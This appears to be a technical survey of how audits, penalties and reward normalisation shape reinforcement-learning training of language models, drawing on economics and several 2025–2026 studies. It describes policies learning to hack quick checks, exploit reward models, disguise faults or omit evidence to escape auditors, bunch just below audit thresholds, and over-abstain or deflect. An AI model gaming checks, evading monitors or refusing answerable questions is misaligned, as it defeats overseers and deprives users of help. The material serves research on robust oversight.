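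The best-known field experiment on audits is Olken (2007), *Monitoring Corruption*. It covered more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia and compared what each village reported spending with what independent engineers estimated the road had cost. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves had little average effect. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* concluded that the reduction more than justified the cost of the audits.

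Missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2% in villages that knew they would be audited, according to J-PAL, a research centre that studies poverty programmes. A 25-fold increase in *p* therefore removed less than a third of the missing spending. Even an audit that is certain to happen can miss misconduct, and the consequences of detection may have been mild. Village elites also hired more of their relatives, a form of corruption that the auditors found harder to detect. This is a problem for any scheme that assumes a single value of *d*, because misconduct can move to wherever *d* is lowest.

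### When the auditor responds too

So far the designer has set the audit rate *p*. But if the auditor is itself a model trained on rewards, *p* depends on whether auditing increases the auditor's reward. Agarwal and colleagues analyse this as a game between a solver, which answers, and an auditor, which decides whether to check. In the simplest version, an audit always finds any fault in the answer.

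The solver earns the same for a sound answer whether or not the auditor checks it. An unsound answer gains an extra *g*, for example because raters find it persuasive, but loses *F* if the auditor checks it. The two kinds of answer earn the same on average when the audit rate is

*p*\* = *g* / *F*

The auditor earns *c* for catching an unsound answer, pays *k* for every audit, and loses a further *m* if the answer turns out to be sound. If a share *a* of answers are sound, an audit earns on average

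(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *m* − *k*

This is zero when

*a*\* = (*c* − *k*) / (*c* + *m*)

At these two values, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. The penalty *F* appears in the formula for the audit rate but not in the one for honesty. The table uses *g* = 0.2, *k* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.5.

| Penalty *F* | Reward per catch *c* | Audit rate | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4% | 60% |
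| 10 | 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 5 | 2 | 4% | 76% |

To see why, suppose the penalty in the first row doubles. At an audit rate of 4%, an unsound answer now gains the solver 0.2 but loses it 0.4 on average in penalties, so the solver gives more sound answers. Audits then catch too little to be worth running, and the auditor cuts back. Once the audit rate drops below 2%, the solver again gains on average from unsound answers. The only equilibrium has half as many audits as before and the same share of sound answers. "Penalty has no impact on crime", a 1990 paper by the political scientist George Tsebelis, gives an analysis of this kind. In this game, a higher reward for catches or audits that take fewer resources would raise the share of sound answers.

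The result assumes that the auditor can adjust freely and that both sides reach the balance. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the balance is not stable in general, so two models that learn in small steps may never reach it. The conclusion also changes if verdicts are noisy and the auditor's reward for a catch is very large. Even a solver that always aims for sound answers then fails often enough to keep the auditor checking everything, which deters well but requires the most auditing.

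Their remedy is to keep changing the rewards during training. They tested it on programming, with the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or abstained. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or let it through. A set of trusted tests determined whether the program was correct, and they gave each outcome a value: 1 for a correct program the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a wrong one it caught, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program it let through. A controller switched among eight tables of training rewards, favouring those that had recently produced high values. Training ran for 80 rounds, each with 75 steps for the solver and 75 for the auditor.

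The main outcome was the share of all attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program, which they call hallucination.

| Method | Wrong programs on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Rewards chosen by the controller | 28.6% |
| One fixed table of detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed reward for correctness only | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The headline 52% reduction is from the best baseline's 59.8% to 28.6%. On 400 newer problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the rate was 56.8% with the controller and 84.0% with the fixed correctness reward. But the solver trained with the controller solved fewer of these problems overall, because it abstained much more often. When the researchers forced it to answer every problem, it failed on 85% of them, about the same as the model before training, and on 99% of those it would have declined. It seems to have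 learned more about when to decline the new problems than how to solve them. The solver trained alone earned nothing for abstaining, and a variant that was rewarded for abstaining did so on nearly every problem.

The run with one fixed table of detailed rewards comes closest to testing the theory. As the solver improved, the auditor had less to gain from checking, and partway through training it let 99.7% of programs pass without a test. But no baseline changed only the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that larger penalties leave honesty unchanged. It also used a single training run per method, and trusted tests determined whether each program was correct. Developers would need deep audits for answers that have no such tests, where they couldn't detect an outcome like "wrong program that got through" without an audit.

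### Committing to an audit rate

The result about penalties no longer holds if the designer commits to an audit rate in advance and keeps it whatever the audits find. With *p* fixed at 5%, the simple break-even formula applies again, and any penalty above 5.13 makes unsupported claims unprofitable. But if deterrence works, the audits find almost nothing but false alarms, and continuing them looks wasteful.

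In the model of *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026), a firm doesn't know whether its inspector is able to audit regularly. Each period without an audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector can't, and after a long enough run the firm violates the rules even if the inspector is trying as hard as it can. A policy in training is updated on the penalties it actually receives, not on announcements or beliefs about inspectors, but a gap in audits could still make it worse. DR Tulu's citations, for example, got worse while its developers had the citation reward switched off. Committing to audits in training requires a program that samples answers at a fixed rate and a budget for expert time that doesn't shrink when failures become rare.

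Agarwal and colleagues propose combining a commitment with screening. A lightweight auditor flags answers it suspects, and a more resource-intensive judge reviews every flagged answer plus a random share of the rest, drawn after the answer and the flag are fixed. If the judge finds a fault that the auditor missed, both the auditor and the model that wrote the answer lose reward, so an auditor can't hide errors by never flagging anything.

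Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are unsound, the auditor flags half of the unsound answers and a tenth of the sound ones, and the judge also reviews 5% of the unflagged answers. The judge then reviews 221 answers, and with the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, the break-even penalty is 0.48. If the judge chose 221 answers at random, it would be 1.16. The size of this reduction depends on how well the auditor chooses which answers to flag. If it flags more sound answers than unsound ones, the random reviews still expose some errors, but may not expose enough to deter unsound answers.

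In this example, 116 of the 221 answers the judge checks are sound. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, find a similar bottleneck in a model of regulators who use AI to monitor firms. When there are too few people to review what the AI flags, its false-positive rate matters as much as its ability to detect violations. Partial investment in monitoring can then create a backlog of reviews instead of deterring violations.

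### Hiding faults from the audit

Penalties also reward making faults harder to find. If better disguise cuts the share of unsupported claims that the auditor detects from 80% to 20%, the break-even penalty rises from 5 to 20. Raising *F* strengthens the incentive to disguise. With a 5% audit rate and a penalty of 5, halving the detection rate from 80% to 40% lowers the average penalty on an unsupported claim by 0.1; with a penalty of 50, it lowers it by 1. This can happen without the policy planning it, because unsupported claims that auditors miss keep their reward, and training reinforces whatever made them hard to catch. A designer can respond by failing any claim whose evidence the auditor can't trace, but this also fails some sound claims that rest on sources the auditor can't obtain.

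Leaving evidence out is a simpler way to avoid an audit, and whether it works depends on how the auditor chooses what to examine. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied explanations that report how much each factor influenced a model's answer, and computed the highest-reward report for a perfectly rational agent under different audit rules. When factors with a larger reported influence were more likely to be checked, the best strategy was to report 36.9% of the factors as having no influence. A bonus for completeness instead led the agent to overstate the influence of factors that had none. When the audits did not depend on the report, truthful reporting was always best. Making just 10% of auditing independent of the report recovered about 98% truthful reporting. Language models given explicit reward tables also switched from omitting factors to reporting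 them truthfully when the audits stopped depending on the report.

Citation audits have the same problem if the auditor samples only from the sources an answer cites, because the auditor then never checks whether the answer left out a contrary study. Using some audits to run a fresh search on the user's question would close this gap.

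## What audits do inside reinforcement learning

The break-even formula assumes an agent that knows the audit rate and the penalty and compares averages before acting. A policy in training doesn't have this knowledge, and training only shifts it towards those of its own answers that scored well. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" in a reduced sense, in which a training signal incentivizes a behaviour if it makes that behaviour locally more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. So a penalty changes the policy only when it is applied to an answer the policy has produced.

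In the ibuprofen example, the auditor catches answer A's unsupported claim 4% of the time. The other 96% of the time, the rater's score stands and the update makes such answers more likely. If the policy writes 50 of them, there is a 13% chance that none is penalized.

Early luck of this kind can compound, because the policy produces its own training examples. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check sets the score. Their check accepts every right answer and also some wrong ones. They find that part of the pressure towards the accepted wrong answers is proportional to the share of accepted answers that are already wrong, so this part grows as the errors spread. The rest depends on whether learning to write right answers also favours the accepted wrong ones, and it can work for or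 against them.

They also prove that studying the training record can't reliably expose such errors without some outside knowledge of the task. Suppose every accepted answer is right in one world and some are wrong in another, but the check returns the same verdicts in both. The policy then receives the same rewards, makes the same updates and leaves the same record, so any alarm based on that record goes off in both worlds or in neither. Audits help because they bring in information the check doesn't have.

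### Dividing by the audit probability

Survey statisticians faced a similar problem. If they question one household in twenty, they count each reply twenty times, which makes the total correct on average. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson described the general method in 1952. In training, it is called inverse-propensity weighting.

Let *a* be the score an answer has received, *c* the score it would have after an audit, and *p* the probability of an audit. An answer that escapes the audit keeps *a*. An audited answer receives

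*a* + (*c* − *a*) / *p*

The average score is then

(1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × [*a* + (*c* − *a*) / *p*] = *c*

This is exactly what the answer would have scored if somebody had audited everything, so the method is unbiased. The cost appears in the variance, which is

(*c* − *a*)² × (1 − *p*) / *p*

For answer A and its bad citation, *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.3. The table assumes that an audit always finds the fault.

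| Audit probability | Score if audited | Average score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 20% | −1.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 5% | −9.2 | 0.3 | 4.75 |
| 1% | −49.2 | 0.3 | 24.75 |

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the advantage is an answer's reward minus the group mean, the audit scheme affects the average update only through each answer's audit probability multiplied by its deduction. This is Becker's equivalence again, but it holds only for the average. When audits are rare, most updates push the model the wrong way and a few push it back very hard. Moya and colleagues add that any single correction may then fail to oppose the fault. Practical training also clips and rescales large updates, so the equivalence may fail even for the average.

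### How group normalisation caps a penalty

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which limits the effect of a huge deduction. If the auditor catches answer A and deducts 5, the break-even penalty, A's advantage falls from +1.39 to −1.73. A deduction of 50 also gives −1.73.

If the auditor has a 4% chance of catching answer A, A's average advantage is therefore about +1.26, and A is still the most strongly reinforced of the four drafts. Under group normalisation, no penalty can bring A's average advantage below zero unless the auditor catches more than about 44% of such answers.

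Li and colleagues work through a case with a group of eight answers, where a pass earns 1.2 and an ordinary failure 0.2. Four of the answers are hacks, meaning that they pass a quick check without solving the problem, and the other four fail. The audit probability is 0.28, and a full audit would give each hack −0.8. Inverse-propensity weighting therefore gives a caught hack

1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2) / 0.28 = −5.94

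If the audit catches one of the four hacks, that hack's advantage is −2.42. The lowest possible advantage in a group of eight is about −2.47, so a larger deduction would have almost no further effect. The three hacks that escaped get +0.59 each, because the caught one lowers the group's mean. Li and colleagues add up the advantages given to hacks, divide by the group size, and average over the number of hacks the audit might catch. The result is +0.47 with no audits, −0.47 with every pass audited, and +0.02 with the inverse-propensity method. That method's correction is unbiased before normalisation, but after normalisation it leaves hacks with almost no net advantage or penalty.

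In one training run with random audits, inverse-propensity weighting and no division by the standard deviation, hacks made up 0.8% of answers over the last ten steps. In a run with the division switched on, they made up 19.1%.

### Two reward models that could not check facts

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Becker's equivalence by varying the size of fines during training in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They treat the policy as a firm and the reward model as its regulator. In this analogy, rent is reward without true quality behind it. Economists use the word for income gained without producing matching value.

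The policies and reward models had between one and two billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The reinforcement learning runs used the first two. Each reward model learned to predict which of two answers a stronger scorer would prefer. This scorer, which supplied the gold reward, was the average of two reward models built on eight-billion-parameter models. Wang and colleagues put all the scores on one scale, in standard deviations, and defined

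rent = reward model's score − gold reward

Training ran for 600 steps, with eight answers to each of 64 prompts at every step. The reward model's scores kept rising while the gold reward levelled off. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in score was rent.

The researchers tested what the policies had learned by asking them 300 factual questions and another 300 about made-up studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies.

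| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | none yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could verify facts, and they rewarded different kinds of answers. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen reward model scored invented specifics 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above an honest statement of uncertainty, and the policies trained on it invented specifics nearly every time. The Llama reward model favored answers that looked diligent, and the policies trained on it learned to deflect, typically by explaining how the user could look the answer up. Both habits are kinds of apparent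 support, and both lowered the share of correct answers. Policies scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher with a reward model from their own family, but they were no more able to exploit it.

In contrast, the policies agreed with users' wrong suggestions as often after training as before. The reward models gave these answers about the same score as answers that resisted the suggestion, although the gold reward for agreeing was much lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that training increases the faults a reward model rewards, while those it only fails to penalize persist without growing.

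### Frequent mild fines and rare severe ones

The audits used the Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model. An answer that escaped the audit kept the reward model's score. An audited answer received

*R* = gold reward − *F* × max(0, rent − *τ*)

The tolerance *τ* is the level of rent that only 10% of answers exceeded before reinforcement learning. The audit replaced the reward model's score with the gold reward and penalized any rent above *τ*.

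Suppose the reward model scores an answer at 2.0, the gold reward scores it at 0.8, and the tolerance is 0.7. The answer's rent is 1.2, which is 0.5 over the tolerance. An audit changes its reward to 0.8 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.7 if *F* = 5, or to −24.2 if *F* = 50.

Wang and colleagues then varied *p* and *F* while keeping *p* × *F* equal to 1, so that a given amount of rent incurred the same expected fine in every setting. Becker's model predicts the same behaviour in all of them. Two language models from an unrelated family judged each trained model's answers to 300 prompts against the answers from before reinforcement learning.

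| Condition | Answers audited | *F* | Judges prefer the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0% | none | 66.6% |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| In between | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Gold reward without a fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted audit | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | none | 75.7% |

The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in *p*, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5 points. Auditing 2% of answers with *F* = 50 cut the share of the score gain that was rent from 41% to 20%, but barely beat no audit in the judges' comparisons.

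Wang and colleagues favour noise as the explanation. They didn't divide the advantages by their standard deviation, so nothing limited the size of the penalties. The most extreme advantage was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 when they audited 20% of answers, and −28.7 when they audited 2%. At 2%, a few penalised answers dominate every update, and the policy learns from whatever else those answers happened to contain.

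Moving along the line changes more than certainty and severity, because a higher audit rate also feeds more gold reward into training. The run without fines separates out this effect at a 5% audit rate, where the gold reward alone added 1.4 points and the fine added another 2.9. There was no such run at 20%, where the gold reward would matter more. Nearly all the gain along the line came between 2% and 5%, and raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% added half a point. With three runs per condition, the result is better evidence against very rare audits than for very frequent ones.

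Targeted audits checked answers that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than a Llama reward model trained on the same data did. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for this gap so that 5% of answers would have been audited before reinforcement learning. As the policy changed, the two reward models disagreed more, and the audited share rose to 8.2%. Targeted audits reached a higher win rate than random audits of 5% of answers, but only because more answers were audited. They raised the win rate by 0.26 points per thousand audits, compared with 0.28 points for random audits.

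The policy can also learn to stay just below a fixed audit threshold. Tax economists look for similar behavior in income data, where taxpayers bunch just below the level at which a higher rate begins. Using their method, Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more answers just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 points, so the difference may be due to chance. The total number of audits rose, so the policy wasn't escaping them on a large scale.

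### Auditing the groups where a hack gains most

Li and colleagues asked which answers a designer should check with a fixed number of audits, and what score a caught hack should receive.

The experiments used two sets of programming and arithmetic tasks, with models of four and three billion parameters. A quick check set the reward, but the models could pass it without solving the task. A strict check separated real solutions from these hacks. The runs lasted 40 steps and started from models that already hacked the quick check in about a quarter of their answers.

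Their choice of penalty follows from how advantages work. In the programming task, a pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains four hacks and twelve failures. Each hack has an advantage of +1.68 and each failure −0.56. If the auditor catches all four hacks and scores them like ordinary failures, every answer has 0.5 and every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing from the group, although the audit has found four cheats. If a caught hack instead gets

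2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5

which is as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it, the advantages reverse exactly. Each hack now has −1.68 and each failure +0.56.

A hack gains the most when few other answers in its group pass. If *k* of the *K* answers in a group pass and the rest earn the same lower score, the advantage of a pass is

√[(*K* − 1) × (*K* − *k*) / (*K* × *k*)]

In a group of 16, this is 3.75 for a lone pass, 1.68 when four pass and 0.56 when twelve pass. Reversing a lone hack takes one audit, while reversing twelve hacks in one group takes twelve audits that each achieve much less. Li and colleagues therefore audited whole groups, fewest passes first, until they had used up a budget of a third of all passing answers in the programming task and 28% in the arithmetic task. They proved that this ordering is the best of its kind for a single update if an audit becomes less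 valuable as the number of passes in the group rises.

In the programming task, each scheme below except the first had three runs, with the same penalty and the same budget rule.

| Audit scheme | Hacks among answers, last ten steps |
|---|---|
| No audits | 53.4% |
| Single answers at random | 45.6–55.8% |
| Whole groups at random | 36.3–51.7% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.16% |

Auditing the groups with few passes nearly ended the hacking within about ten steps. It took roughly half as many strict checks as either random scheme, because the audit budget shrinks as hacks disappear. On problems outside the training set, hacks made up at most 0.3% of answers, compared with 49% to 62% after random group audits, and the models solved about the same share of those problems either way. In the arithmetic task, the one run with random group audits ended with 50.1% hacks, compared with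 0.08% when the audits targeted groups with few passes, and it got fewer new problems right.

Starting audits with the groups that had the fewest passes failed without the harsher penalty. When caught hacks scored the same as ordinary failures, auditing the eight lowest-passing groups left a hack rate of 46.4%. The share of hacks that fell in groups where at least 12 of the 16 answers passed also rose from about half to over 80%, and this rule audits those groups last.

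A larger penalty also failed with a smaller audit budget. Auditing 20% of passing answers was enough to suppress hacking, but when the auditor checked only 10%, two runs ended with 40% and 45% hacks. Li and colleagues tried to make up for the missing audits with a penalty of −11.5. Hacking fell to about 2%, but it climbed back to 10% by the end of the run and reached 45% within ten steps of further training. Enlarging the correction after normalisation, where the standard deviation can't cancel it, did work with 10% of answers audited.

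The same idea gives a method that stays unbiased under normalisation, which Li and colleagues took from a blog post by Nazmus Sakib, Sadif Ahmed and Nafiu Rahman. The trainer computes a group's normalised advantages with and without the audit, divides the difference by the audit probability, and adds the result to the unaudited advantages. This reduced hacking to between 0.35% and 2.2% in the arithmetic task, but the models solved 8.0 to 11.5 points fewer new problems than those trained with the ordered audits. With single-answer inverse-propensity weighting without normalisation, the shortfall was 6.1 to 11.8 points.

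Auditing every passing answer gave results within about two points of the ordered audits, which used only 28% as many checks, so the target of these methods can't explain their lower accuracy. Much of the loss seems to come from noise, and from spreading audits evenly across groups when they matter more in some than in others. In one run, shifting the unbiased method's audits towards groups with fewer passes recovered most of the lost accuracy. A slightly biased but steady correction can therefore train a better model than a noisier one that is right on average.

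### Correcting the update directly

Moya and colleagues change the update instead of the reward. They estimate which direction in parameter space makes hacks more likely, using the audited hacks and dividing by the audit probability, and then move the policy in the opposite direction. Right answers and hacks share the same parameters, so this can also suppress right answers. To prevent that, they first remove the part of the correction that would change how often the check accepts answers. If the total acceptance rate is the same as it would have been without the correction and hacks fall, right answers have to rise. They call this selective control.

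The test used a language model with half a billion parameters on a task of replacing digits according to a rule. The quick check covered only part of the answer, and the prompt gave the model an easy way to get that part right and the rest wrong. Over 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the share of answers that passed the check rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

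With the correction and an audit of every accepted answer, the model ended at 97.2% correct, and training used an average of 292.6 audits per run. When the researchers audited a random quarter of accepted answers, it reached 95.2% with 72.0 audits. The simpler version, which kept the whole correction, learned more slowly at first but did as well in the end, reaching 96.1% with a quarter of the answers audited.

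Random audits at a low rate probably worked here because the implementation rescales every correction to be at least as large as the ordinary update, which cancels the division by the audit probability. A batch in which the auditor catches a single hack therefore gets a full-sized correction against hacking, and no batch gets an enormous one.

The method has not yet worked well outside its original setting. When Li and colleagues tried the original rule on their three-billion-parameter model, the policy collapsed within one step. With their adapted version, hacks rose to 64.8%. Removing the projection brought that down to 15.2%, still far worse than with the ordered audits. These were single runs, and the original method's guarantees don't cover the adaptation.

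### Why random audits worked in one study and failed in the other

Wang and colleagues report that random audits are as efficient as targeted ones, while Li and colleagues report that random audits barely restrain hacking. Applying the break-even calculation to their penalties resolves much of the disagreement.

In Li's programming task, a hack earns 3.5, and a caught hack gets −2.5, a drop of 6. If a random third of the passes face an audit, a hack earns on average

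3.5 − 0.33 × 6 = 1.52

An honest failure earns 0.5, so hacking still earns more. With this penalty, random audits would have to cover more than half of all passing answers before an honest failure scored as well as a hack. Hacking also scores higher in the arithmetic task, where a hack averages 0.64 and a failure 0.2. Ordered audits avoid this problem because they almost always check the low-pass groups, so a hack in one of those groups is penalized nearly every time.

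Wang's fines, by contrast, are large enough to make extra rent unprofitable. With *p* × *F* = 1, each extra unit of rent above the tolerance gains 1 − *p* from the answers that escape the audit and loses 1 in expected fines, for a net loss of *p*. At *p* = 0.02, that loss is only 0.02 per unit.

The two papers also computed advantages differently. Wang and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation, so a large penalty kept its effect. Li and colleagues did divide in their random-audit runs, where a larger penalty alone would not have been a reliable fix. With a penalty of −11.5 and 40% of passes audited, the average reward for a hack is −2.5, well below that of a failure. Yet random audits of whole groups failed to suppress hacking in both runs, and random audits of single answers succeeded in one run but ended at 13.7% hacks in the other. When Li and colleagues scaled up the penalty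 by inverse-propensity weighting and switched off the division, random audits kept hacks below 1% in all three runs. Both papers thus find that random audits can work if the penalty makes up for the audit rate and normalisation doesn't cancel the penalty.

The studies also measured different things. Wang measured a judge's win rate, which can improve by degrees, so random audits at a 5% rate count as a success for recovering a little under half of the gain from gold reward on every answer. Li tracked hacks that earned exactly as much reward as real solutions. These either died out or took over, as one would expect from the self-reinforcing pressure in Moya's analysis, so an audit scheme that is merely too weak looks the same as one that has no effect.

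The studies also targeted audits differently. Wang's rule targeted suspicious answers by applying a threshold to each answer on its own, and a policy can learn to stay below it. Li's rule targeted groups in which an undetected hack would have the most influence, which depends on how the other drafts fare. Li's rule seems harder to evade, but hacks spread into high-pass groups when the penalty was too mild, which suggests that faults can still collect where answers aren't audited.

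An unsupported citation that survives a spot check resembles Li's hacks, because it earns the same credit as a supported one. A persuasive tone is closer to Wang's rent, because it raises a rater's score incrementally. A random deep audit of 5% of answers might reduce persuasive tone but have almost no effect on unsupported citations. All these results come from models with at most four billion parameters, and the auditor was always a program or a larger reward model that could have checked every answer. Li and colleagues assume that their strict check makes no mistakes, and they note that a check with blind spots would push the policy towards them.

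## Abstaining and hedging when failed checks are penalised

A policy that loses reward when its answers fail a check can respond by getting more of them right. It can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know, or hedge, by wording its claims so loosely that no check will fail them. Some abstention is welcome. In the ibuprofen example, answer B is better than answer A because it admits a gap. It is hard to set rewards so that the policy abstains on the questions it would get wrong and answers the rest.

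### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*k*, and that a check settles every answer. If the policy has a chance *q* of being right, answering earns on average

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *k*

This beats the 0 for abstaining when

*q* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. With *k* = 1 the policy should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with *k* = 9 when it is more than 90% likely. Suppose answer A's fifth claim, that a short course is safe, has a 70% chance of being right. With *k* = 1 the claim earns 0.4 on average, so the policy should include it. With *k* = 9 it earns −2 on average, so the policy should leave it out.

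The threshold falls quickly when audits cover only some of the answers. If an unaudited answer earns 1 because it looks well supported, a wrong answer earns 1 with probability 1 − *p* and −*k* with probability *p*. Its average score is 1 − *p* × (1 + *k*), so the penalty that matters is not *k* but

effective penalty = *p* × (1 + *k*) − 1

With 10% audits and *k* = 9, the effective penalty is 0. A certain error then earns as much as abstaining, and a pure guess with any chance of being right earns more. To restore a threshold *t*, the designer needs

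*k* = 1 / (*p* × (1 − *t*)) − 1

| Answers audited | Threshold with *k* = 9 | *k* needed for a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 49 |
| 10% | 0 | 99 |
| 5% | none (a certain error earns 0.5) | 199 |

At a 10% audit rate, inverse-propensity weighting gives a caught error the same score, 1 + (−9 − 1) / 0.1 = −99. The table assumes that an audit finds every error. If it finds 80% of them, the penalty needed rises from 99 to 124. False alarms make abstaining more attractive, since only an answer can fail an audit.

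### The case for penalising errors

Right-or-wrong grading sets *k* to 0, so guessing always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why models still confidently state falsehoods after training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn points when the search fails.

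"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold in their instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident because mistakes cost 9 points. (The paper pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) One model can then do best at every threshold, whereas without a stated threshold a cautious model wins under some graders and a bold one under others. The proposal concerns tests, but in a talk on the paper its co-author Santosh Vempala extended it to the later stages of training, saying that they should also penalise errors more than "I don't know".

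In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that was given retrieved documents and tested on a benchmark of factual questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
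| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-level reward lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time. A Qwen model of similar size, tested without documents on four benchmarks, had a larger drop in right answers, from 22.7% to 18.6%, but its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

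*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. A verifier model compares the whole response with retrieved web pages and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1. By the reasoning above, a policy that maximised only this reward would never answer, because abstaining always earns 1 and answering earns *q* on average. The penalty for drifting from the starting model, which answered nearly everything, counteracts this.

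The balance worked fairly well for Qwen3-8B. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model learned to abstain 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers told it to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, against 20.2% before training, so it hadn't lost knowledge. But it was still far from cautious. It answered about 18% of all questions correctly and 26.8% incorrectly, so even with *k* = 1 it would have scored better by abstaining every time.

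### How abstention takes over

The threshold rule describes an agent that knows its chance of being right and picks the better option, but reinforcement learning only compares the answers in a group. If a group of eight contains seven wrong answers and one abstention, the three-level reward gives the abstention a normalised advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. These advantages are the same for any abstention reward above the score for an error.

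Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that, early in training, models learn about abstaining mostly from groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. They call the result the abstention trap. In their smallest-batch run, an eight-billion-parameter model quickly abstained on every question. Every response then scored 0, so learning stopped. After training with the three-level reward on the same data, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 83.0% of questions, and its right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

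Small changes in the abstention reward can have a large effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied this reward while keeping 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options plus "I don't know". With an abstention reward of *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above (1 + *a*) / 2.

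| Abstention reward | Threshold | Two-billion-parameter model abstained | Four-billion-parameter model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

The first row makes sense, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The last row doesn't make sense for the smaller model, which got nearly half the questions right before training and presumably had a better than 65% chance on some of them. The test set had only about 100 questions, but the jump from 7% to 78% is too large to be noise.

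The mismatch was even greater in *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents to search before answering. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.05, so answering had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right was above 5%. Agents that started without demonstrations of good searches abstained 99.9% of the time, but got 49.3% of the questions right when abstaining earned nothing. Abstaining was probably easier to learn because it takes one step, while a search takes many. A reward model with no explicit abstention score can also teach policies not to answer, as with the policies that learned to deflect.

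Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a policy has trouble getting out. Let *s* be the probability that the policy answers a question and *m* the average score for answering it. The push that training puts on the decision to answer is proportional to

*s* × (1 − *s*) × *m*

The product *s* × (1 − *s*) is 0.25 at *s* = 0.5 and about 0.01 at *s* = 0.01. A policy that almost never answers therefore gets almost no signal to start answering again, even on questions where *m* is positive. The penalty for drifting from the starting model should pull it back, but Che and colleagues show that this pull contains the same factor, so it also shrinks towards zero.

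The policy would settle close to Chow's rule if it could set *s* separately for every question, but it uses the same parameters for all of them. When answering everything would lose points on average, training the policy to abstain on hard questions also lowers *s* for easy ones. The average reward rises towards 0 as this happens, so the training curve appears to show progress.

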